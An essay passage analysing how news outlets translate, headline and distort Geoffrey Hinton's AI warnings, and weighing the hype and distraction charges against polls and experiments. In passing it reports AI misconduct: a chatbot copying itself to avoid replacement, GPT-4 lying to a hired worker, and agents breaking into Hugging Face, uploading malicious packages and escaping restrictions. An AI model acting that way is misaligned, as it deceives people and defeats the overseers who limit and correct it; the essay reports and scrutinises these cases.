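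The proposal probably appealed less to editors than the attack on the company heads. Hinton had already made the proposal on a podcast in October, and readers in Athens or Budapest may not know what the American FDA does or what happened with thalidomide. The attack included three famous names and a swear word, and needed no explanation. TechRadar printed the word in full, Tom's Guide and NDTV used asterisks, and Știrile ProTV softened it to "they don't care at all".

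In 2023 Hinton had no concrete measure to offer. By November 2026 he had one, but most of these readers still got the warning without it. In the health studies, frightening messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action works. A scientist who includes such a statement can still lose the benefit if a journalist cuts the recommendation. Hinton might do better to put the danger and the recommendation in one sentence, which would make it harder to quote the danger alone.

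### What rewriting does to the words

Hinton said of AI that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". Tom's Guide quoted this accurately in its article, but its headline put "We would have been better off never developing it" in quotation marks. NDTV dropped "might" in the text of its article. Omitting "might" turns a possibility that Hinton left open into a judgement that AI was a mistake.

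Rewriters sometimes strengthened the hopeful parts too. Hinton said in English that "we might well put a big effort into" staying in control. Prothom Alo reported that he believes people will be able to make that effort.

When Hinton left Google, he warned that there would be trouble if AI systems got carried away with seeking more control. iefimerida translated this correctly, but HK01's Chinese version replaced "AI systems" with "people", so its readers would have thought he was warning about humans seeking power.

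Știrile ProTV, iefimerida and HK01 also wrongly credit him with the idea of the neural network in the 1970s, though Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described artificial neurons in 1943. All three say he has worked on AI for about 44 years, which would mean he started in about 1982, after having the idea. The error is harmless, but its appearance in three languages suggests that the newsrooms did little checking.

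Some outlets rewrote a rewrite. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart credits its account to the broadcaster bTV, which was already working from the Guardian. If each rewriter keeps the remark about control with the frequency found here, and the second sees only what the first wrote, it survives both steps with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^2\approx 20\% .$$

By the same calculation, the regulator survives about one time in 80. Standart reports in its headline that the father of AI "saw apocalypse", but in the article he denies being a pessimist.

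One news site's headline can become a quotation on another. In November 2025 Hinton talked for an hour with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, mostly about jobs. Landymore (2025) covered the conversation for the website Futurism in *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, a headline that summarized it in the site's own words. The Croatian site tportal based its article, *Nove crne prognoze 'kuma AI-a'*, on Landymore's and put "It will be a total breakdown of society" in quotation marks, as if Hinton had said it. Landymore's article quotes Hinton on unemployment, billionaires and robot soldiers, but does not quote him saying that.

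### The godfather and his headline

Nearly all of these outlets call Hinton a "godfather of AI", most of them in the headline. 444 remarked drily that the British press likes to call him that. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) says the story of how he got the name has reached "mythic status in the tech world".

The label "godfather of AI" lets journalists introduce Hinton without explaining backpropagation, and it isn't false. But it gives him the same authority whatever he is talking about. In October 2026, NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* used it when reporting his opinion of a president, a subject on which he has no special expertise. The label also hides a disagreement, because journalists call Bengio and LeCun godfathers too, and LeCun thinks the other two are wrong about the danger.

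After the label usually comes one quotation. CBS News' *Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* follows the pattern with "People haven't understood what's coming". Since an hour's interview has dozens of quotable sentences and a headline has room for one, the choice largely determines what the story is about. The Guardian's earlier interview with Hinton, from October, shows how far apart the results can be:

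- Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* made it a story about an insult.
- Constantin chose "We're creating alien beings" and presented the interview as a reply to Jensen Huang of Nvidia.
- The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika put in its headline that powerful people want to control society in the name of AI.

In the same interview, Hinton used the bus that nobody would board to explain what he means by 10%. That was the most useful passage for anyone deciding how worried to be, but Common Dreams put it well below the insult. A Trump supporter who stopped at the headline would have learned only that Hinton despises the president, and people tend to trust a scientist less when they think he has taken sides.

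November's headlines were more alike. Most were about how people might have been better off without AI. NDTV and the Latvian site Jauns.lv referred to Chernobyl, the latter in *Pasaulei draud mākslīgā intelekta "Černobiļa"*. HK01's headline was about greed, and the Chinese business site Huxiu's was about Hinton's warning that AI could tear society apart. None of these headlines mentioned the regulator.

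Editors can also present a hope as a remedy. In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AIs would need maternal instincts. The headline of tportal's *'Kum AI-ja' upozorava* offers "the only way" to keep AI from wiping people out. But Hinton was describing the one outcome he thought good, and he admits in the article that he isn't sure how to build such instincts.

### Regret and catastrophe

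Regret makes good news because it is a story about a person. When Hinton left Google, Fortune led with the news that he regretted his life's work. In the same article, he then says he consoles himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. This excuse qualifies much of his regret, and it is also a claim that the technology was coming with or without him.

He later described a narrower regret, one a young researcher could act on. Tportal reported that when he was asked at the Las Vegas conference what he would have done differently, he said he was sorry he had worked only on making AI function and not on making it safe. Three months later, the same site reported that he regrets his life's work.

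By the time Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, reports of his regret were drawing on myth and history. Fortune called him "both Prometheus and Cassandra" and compared him to Robert Oppenheimer, Albert Einstein and Alfred Nobel. Prometheus gave people fire and couldn't take it back, and Cassandra foretold disasters correctly but nobody believed her. The comparison flatters Hinton because it assumes he is right, but neither myth includes anything the reader could act on. It therefore suits a warning without a remedy, but would be a poor way to report on someone who wants a new government agency.

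Journalists notice when a warning comes without a remedy. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton, the best-known person warning about AI, admitting that he had no simple solution. The article then turned to a pause in AI development, the best-known proposal and the nearest thing to a remedy at the time, under the sub-heading "But no A.I. pause?" It reported that Hinton rejected the idea.

One article's headline called AI "a bigger threat" than climate change. Hinton had told Reuters that he wouldn't like to devalue climate change and that AI *might* end up being more urgent. A headline that ranks two dangers is more striking than one that just lists them, but this ranking invited an argument with people who worry about the climate, many of whom might otherwise have listened.

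Coverage can be more thorough than this. Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker told Nieman Storyboard, a site about long-form journalism, that he read a textbook on deep learning and took an online course in linear algebra before he felt ready to ask Hinton to explain his work. His 10,000-word profile appeared in November 2023, and Nieman Storyboard praised it as nuanced. But very few people will read a profile that long, and a reporter with an hour to write the story can't prepare this way.

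### One sceptic for balance

Journalists often quote someone who disagrees to avoid seeming to take sides. This practice has a poor reputation in climate reporting. A 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analyzed 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were causing the warming, which scientists overwhelmingly held, and the view that natural changes were causing it.

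AI researchers are divided about extinction, so a report is fairer if it includes a sceptic. But the sceptic often gets too little space to be useful. NDTV's October article says that LeCun has "dismissed these doomsday predictions" but gives none of his reasons, so readers have no help in weighing his view against the warnings. It spends longer on Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash and suspects the companies' motives. The article also exaggerates the warning by attributing to Hinton and others a 10 to 20% chance of extinction "within the next decade", when Hinton's period was thirty years.

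Ajker Patrika did better. It gave several sentences to Huang's complaint that Hinton's forecasts have all been wrong and that frightening people does society no good. It then included Hinton's reply that he was describing a risk, not predicting an event. Readers could see what the two men disagreed about, but Huang sells chips and is not an AI researcher, and the coverage didn't tell readers what most researchers think.

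An expert quoted for balance may disagree with something other than the warning. tportal set Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts against the view of Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI". She rejected the proposal because she wants AI that protects human dignity and autonomy. A hurried reader could easily mistake her objection to his remedy for disbelief in the danger.

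None of the nine November rewrites quoted a scientist who thinks Hinton is mistaken. Several mentioned Trump's opposition to global rules, which makes the argument look like one between a scientist and a politician. Mediafax, in Romania, followed Hinton's warning with two more, the second from a former Google DeepMind employee who thinks AI could kill everyone. Atom Heart Magazine reminded its readers that these were forecasts and that nobody can say whether the accident will happen, which is more useful than most quotations from sceptics.

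### The word "doomer"

Hinton told the Guardian that he is not a "doomer". In the 2000s, people on internet forums used the word for those who expected oil to run short and civilisation to collapse. In arguments about AI, people now apply it to nearly everyone who mentions extinction in public. Kennedy, the Channel 4 journalist, calls the head of Anthropic "Doomer Dario", though he runs one of the companies building the most powerful models and presumably doesn't expect them to cause human extinction.

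The label puts Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain of disaster if anyone builds a superintelligence, together with Hinton, who says 10 to 20%. Measured in odds, the gap between his own lower figure and the 99% he attributes to the prophets of doom is

$$\frac{0.99/0.01}{0.10/0.90}=891 .$$

Hinton rejects the word "doom" because he thinks a large effort could still succeed. A person who believes in doom has no reason to ask for a regulator, so people with these two views should want different things.

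The label "Doomer" also lets opponents refute one person's argument and claim to have refuted everyone given the label. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because they had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. That is a reasonable point against people who expected a single runaway system, but Hinton's argument about subgoals applies equally if five companies are tied for the lead.

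Translators had trouble with the word "doomer", so what Hinton denies being varies between outlets. In Mediafax, Standart and HK01 he denies being a pessimist, which is the least accurate version, since he forecasts a major disaster within fourteen months. In Știrile ProTV and Atom Heart Magazine he denies being a catastrophist. 444 kept the English word and explained that he doesn't necessarily think AI will exterminate humanity, which is close to what he means. iefimerida defined doomers as people who treat AI purely as a threat. The Arabic site Lebanon24 reported his denial and also called him extremely pessimistic, and it was arguably right to do both. Kommersant left out the denial and reminded readers that he had said AI could destroy humanity.

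### What most AI news is about

Researchers who have counted news articles about AI found that, at least until late 2022, the press wrote about much besides catastrophe, although someone who follows Hinton through the news could get a different impression.

J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University analysed 760 articles about AI that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues examined 399 articles that five American newspapers published between 2009 and 2018. Business and technology was the main topic, and journalists mentioned benefits more often than risks, though they described the risks more specifically. Ethan Fast and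 Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of AI coverage in the New York Times, up to 2016. They found more optimism than pessimism throughout, but worries about losing control of AI grew towards the end.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed how news media covered AI. In *Minds and Machines*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund compared coverage from the six months before the release with coverage from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from the most visited free English-language news sites and used software to sort more than 49,000 sentences by the situation each described. Attention to AI rose tenfold. Journalists relied more on experts and political leaders, associated AI more closely with danger, and described it in more human terms.

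News coverage can associate AI more closely with danger and still be mostly about other things. If, to use invented figures, frightening articles went from one in ten to two in ten, the association would have doubled, but most articles would still be about something else. The tenfold growth in the number of articles matters more to an ordinary reader, who would then see twenty times as many frightening articles as before.

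Before ChatGPT, news coverage of AI was clearly dominated by company news and benefits. Coverage then shifted towards danger, but these studies don't establish how far. Their samples end at about the time Hinton left Google, before almost every warning described here and three years before the break-in at Hugging Face, so news in 2026 may not have the same proportions.

### A whole book on the danger

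Authors control what stays in their book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave Yudkowsky and Soares room to explain why training could produce a machine with goals nobody chose, tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity, and set out their proposed treaty. It became a bestseller, with endorsements from the actor Stephen Fry and the former central banker Ben Bernanke.

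David Shariatmadari, in the Guardian, found the book clear, though its conclusions are hard to accept. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who already took the danger seriously, approved of the project and most of the argument. He thought the story of Sable was the weakest part because it was needlessly dramatic and would put off people who already suspected that the subject was science fiction.

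Hostile reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticized both its style and its reasoning. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared reading it to being shut in a room with annoying students on their first magic mushrooms. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed, and the headline on his review answers the book's title by beginning "No, AI isn't going to kill us all". In the Atlantic, Adam Becker complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had no scientific case for their kind of superintelligence, and his headline called people like them "useful idiots".

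The most useful criticism came from Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, who knows the authors' earlier work well. She argued that their case depends on AI making a sudden leap in ability, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. If AI improves gradually, engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems before they build one that could kill everybody, but after a sudden leap, the first serious failure may do so. Hinton's hope for a recoverable accident also depends on AI improving gradually.

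Because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a whole book, nobody could say that they had left out the remedy or hidden their reasoning. But many more people will see its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, than read its argument, and the title has the certainty that Hinton keeps trying to avoid. The headline of Steven Levy's WIRED article about them, "The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All", omits the "if" on which their whole campaign for a treaty depends.

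## The charges of hype and distraction

The Atlantic's headline about "useful idiots" implied that people who warn of extinction are helping someone else, and critics who say this usually mean the AI companies. They call the warnings hype because a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, so warning about it advertises the product and flatters its makers. They also say that worry about extinction distracts from present harms, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. The same people often make both charges, but each needs its own evidence, because a warning can distract people even if it is sincere, and may not distract anyone even if it is an advertisement.

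### Warnings as advertising

Critics made both charges within days of the pause letter of March 2023. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and four researchers who had worked on that paper objected: the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, they supported some of the letter's requests, such as labelling machine-made images and text, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

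Their objection was partly about money, but they also thought that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" persuade readers that there is somebody behind a chatbot's words. Readers then trust the chatbot's answers too much, and when it does harm, they blame it instead of the company that built it.

Other critics are blunter about the commercial motive. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a similar case to Fortune's business readers. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, compares the heads of AI companies to mobsters running a protection racket, because they offer to save people from something they are building. Gebru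 told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies were attempting "a ploy for regulatory capture", which means gaining control of the rules meant to restrain them. She would rather courts applied existing laws.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find no evidence that warnings caused this growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and alarmed the scientists. Uuk isn't neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the explanation is still plausible.

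Swoboda and colleagues also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. That comparison is weaker, because causing cancer doesn't make cigarettes a better product, whereas an AI that could outwit a government could presumably also do a lot of profitable office work.

A warning may be true even if it serves as an advertisement. If a company head would warn of extinction whatever he believed, his warning is not evidence for or against the danger. Conservative listeners in the Engagious focus groups seem to have discounted such warnings already.

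### Critics with nothing to sell

Hinton has no model to advertise, so the commercial version of the charge hardly applies to him. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, makes a version that might, because it doesn't require the critic to have a product. In 2021 he introduced the word "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines as criticism that both depends on and feeds the hype about a technology. The critic accepts and repeats a company's boast about what its product can do, adding that this would be terrible. In a later essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained about academics who denounce the harm technology does but study whatever is newest and most hyped, even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

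Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word differently, for exaggerated self-criticism by people in the industry. That sense doesn't easily apply to a retired professor, but Vinsel's could. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) fairly observes that well-meaning academics who talk about existential risk can unintentionally promote the companies' interests.

A story Hinton told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025 is good evidence for this. He said that researchers had told a chatbot they were going to replace it, then discovered it had copied itself onto another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". He left out details reported in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The researchers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost", told it that nothing else mattered, and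 given it an email explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card, a document describing a new model's tests and failures.

The same essay traces another popular story to an OpenAI system card. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told several audiences that GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, and lied to the worker by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI didn't mention in the card that researchers had told the model to hire somebody and had given it an account and a false name.

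A company can therefore publish an alarming paragraph, and a famous man with nothing to sell can repeat it to a much larger audience. This is criti-hype in Vinsel's sense. Hinton left out the same kind of detail when he told the blackmail story, and including it would make him more persuasive to informed listeners.

The omission doesn't refute his argument about subgoals, which he repeated to Quanta. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that people don't pursue their goals that way, since someone sent for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. Her example shows that an intelligent agent needn't seek power. But the person fetching coffee is also restrained by wanting friends and a quiet life, and nobody knows whether an AI would have any similar restraint.

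Quanta's essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AIs will trick or destroy people to avoid a shutdown, unless people tell them to. It appeared in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents weren't trying to avoid a shutdown, so the essay could still be right about survival instincts. It is less reassuring about harm, since Mitchell herself warned in it that systems with access to a bank account could do something catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

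Whether a warning is hype also depends on how capable the systems are. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender compare language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", a toy that answers questions at random, and deny that they can reason. If that were right, almost any warning of catastrophe would be hype. But AI systems can spend several days breaking into a company, which a toy that answers at random could not do. Critics can make the much better objection that a break-in is still very far from extinction.

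### When companies hold back their products

A company that withholds a product seems to believe its own warning, because the purpose of hype is to sell. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic let only a few companies it had vetted, including Apple and Amazon, use the model.

The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* treats this as a sales technique. Anthropic publicised its decision with a slick video while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2019, OpenAI had similarly called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, but it released the model later and gained mainly public curiosity. But the article also calls the evidence about Mythos "unsettling", because the model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating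 systems.

A company that cared only about profit would withhold a model whenever the publicity was worth more than the lost sales. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is therefore evidence of sincerity only if the company lost more in sales than it gained in publicity, and nobody outside Anthropic can work out whether it did.

OpenAI's later decisions are harder to explain as advertising, since a company's inability to control its products will attract few customers. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. In September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would stop training its most capable models and running them with tools until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

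Outsiders also discovered some of the break-ins before OpenAI admitted to them. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that researchers caught OpenAI's agents uploading about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code library that many programmers rely on, and that OpenAI insisted this was "benign". A company trying to make its product sound frightening would be unlikely to describe the incident that way.

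Critics could answer that OpenAI paused because it was worried about lawsuits and Congress. That would explain the pauses even if no one there feared extinction, but it would also mean that the pauses were not advertising. A critic who attributes every release to greed and every withheld release to marketing is making a charge that can't be disproved.

### What a distraction would be

Margaret Mitchell made the distraction charge most sharply in March 2023, when Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted her as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." At the time, she and her colleagues listed harms that the pause letter had left out, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies. Hanna and Bender later added wrongful arrests and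 software that cheats workers of their wages.

Calling something a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than whatever it displaces. If Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is right, someone who shifted their attention from biased hiring software to extinction would have improved their priorities. The critics think the danger is imaginary, so they consider any attention to it too much. Evidence about attention can't settle that disagreement, but it can show whether attention shifts at all. Attention could shift in people's minds, in the news, or in budgets and laws, and a finding about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

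### Whether readers forget present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one, and registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they couldn't choose them after seeing the results. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

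Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

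Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up likelihood and importance, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

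| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
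| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

$P$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment allows for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses and about $0.05\times69\approx3.5$ of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all the effects were zero.

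The headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction. Ratings of present harms also rose slightly in most comparisons, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. Only the rise in the first experiment was clearly more than chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed the 5% threshold. It means that people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter a little less. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Before adjustment, the third result had $P=0.45$, which corresponds to a difference of 0.755 standard errors, so its 95% confidence interval is

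$$0.11\pm1.96\times\frac{0.11}{0.755}\approx0.11\pm0.29 ,$$

or from −0.18 to 0.40. A fall of more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans like these. Half of the people in the second experiment were British, so a difference between the countries is possible, but chance is a simpler explanation.

People worried more about present harms throughout. In the third experiment, even those who had just read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd because existential harms could end humanity. Perhaps the scale, which stopped at ten, was too short to show the difference.

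Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, welcomed the study and admitted he had been wrong about distraction. He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

The experiments have limits. People rated the dangers soon after reading five headlines, whereas the critics worry about months of coverage. Participants could also give every danger a ten, while newspaper editors and senators have limited space and time and must choose which dangers to address. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) limits the claim in the same way, and points out that the experiments didn't test effects on funding,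 expertise or regulators' attention.

### News, money and law

In June 2023 the journal Nature told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines. The editors worried that such talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. The journal's complaint assumes that there is a fixed amount of discussion to go round, but news about AI grew about tenfold after ChatGPT. If coverage grows $g$-fold while the share about present harms falls from $s_0$ to $s_1$, readers still get more about present harms than before as long as

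$$g\,s_1>s_0 .$$

With $g=10$, the amount would still increase even if the share fell by almost nine tenths. Swoboda and colleagues report that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread, though searches don't measure press coverage.

On 9 September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a colleague's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years was "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recalls the exchange and repeats Bender's complaint that journalists either ignore critical voices or put them in a "sceptics box". She may well be right, but a programme could invite more sceptics about extinction and still never mention wrongful arrests.

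Funding doesn't seem to have shifted away from work on present harms in 2023, when warnings of extinction became common. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, so its support grew from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on such harms. But grants take months to arrange, and nobody knows what these organisations would have received without Hinton's warnings.

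Lawmakers mostly behaved the same way. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills against fake images and vetoed the one about catastrophes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that members of the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers. The Bletchley Park summit is the clearest counterexample, since three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects close to catastrophe and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think an international summit should concentrate on dangers that cross borders, just as litter gets little attention at climate summits.

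Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. By September 2026, members of Congress were holding briefings about losing control of AI, and the earlier figures can't show what other issues those briefings displaced.

An imaginary danger can distract lawmakers from real harm. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* discusses emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces or voices. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper treats as a fanciful worry. Campaigners had to push for the law to deal with the harm the software was actually doing. They succeeded, so the distraction was temporary.

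### Laws that serve both worries

People who disagree about extinction can often support the same rules. DAIR's four critics wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products do. Someone who fears an AI takeover could want the same things. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. In a country where nobody trusts the news, for instance, people would find it harder to agree on what to do in an emergency.

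Measures against AI's present harms overlap only partly with measures against an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction charge, accept that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover. The limit on AI chips that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would do little for someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program. *Views on AI aren't binary* describes how companies can exploit this gap by appearing to ask for regulation while escaping rules on "lesser" technologies that nobody expects to end the world.

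How a law is drafted therefore matters more than which danger inspired it. A public register of AI incidents could serve both groups if it had to include wrongful arrests as well as escaped agents. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed a letter requesting a record of containment failures, which would not cover wrongful arrests.

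## What experiments and polls show about public response

Politicians who are considering a law on AI look at polls to see whether voters want one, and campaigners run experiments to find out which warnings work. Their questions measure at least four different things, and a headline such as "Americans fear AI" could refer to any of them:

- belief in the danger, which is how likely people think a harm is
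- worry, which is how concerned they say they are when someone asks
- salience, which is how high AI comes among all the problems they care about
- willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, joining a protest or changing their vote

People can worry about something without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned in September that future AI could threaten human survival. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that two weeks later, only 33% said AI's growth brings a "high risk" of human extinction. Most of the 40-point gap comes from the 35% who told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat" concerned. The share who were "very" concerned, 38%, is close to ABC's figure. It is sensible to be somewhat concerned about extinction while thinking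 it unlikely, as Hinton's bus example shows.

People can also worry about a problem but rank it below others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls around that time, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

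Worry doesn't always lead to action either. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take his job, and he brought up the film *Terminator* and didn't seem to find it absurd. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told the Associated Press, in an article the Los Angeles Times published as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

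### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI's risks. With colleagues from the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

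They used a best-worst method, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw 15 screens, each with four messages that a computer had picked at random, and chose the most and the least compelling of the four. Each person therefore saw each message an average of

$$\frac{15\times4}{18}\approx3.3\ \text{times},$$

and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. If people chose it as best $B$ times and as worst $W$ times in $N$ appearances, the simplest score for the message is

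$$s=\frac{B-W}{N},$$

which runs from −1, if everyone always rejects it, to +1, if everyone always prefers it.

The method prevents people from giving every message four out of five, as many do on a rating scale. It is also precise enough that even fairly small gaps between messages reflect real preferences. If everyone chose at random, a message shown 3,500 times would rarely score more than about 0.02 from zero.

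Messages about jobs did best. The three messages about children came next and did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. For jobs and children, simply stating a risk worked better than appealing to consensus or telling a story. This is discouraging for scientists, who often rely on the agreement of other scientists.

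Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate the result in their abstract, where they call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In their detailed results, it ranks last or second-to-last in most groups but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Their ranking is probably right for these messages in October 2025, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail. Every screen produces one best choice and one worst, so the scores must average zero across the 18 messages. One of the six themes has to come first and another last, whether all of them would move people to act or none would. Suppose that 1% of people would write to their representative without seeing any message, 3% after a message about extinction, and 5% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it tripled the number of letters. The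 test had no control group, so it couldn't measure that increase.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one sentence, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averages about zero, which is in the middle of the themes tested. A badly written sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score by a similar amount.

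People's predictions about their own behaviour are also unreliable, and the campaigners' focus groups suggest a particular problem with jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

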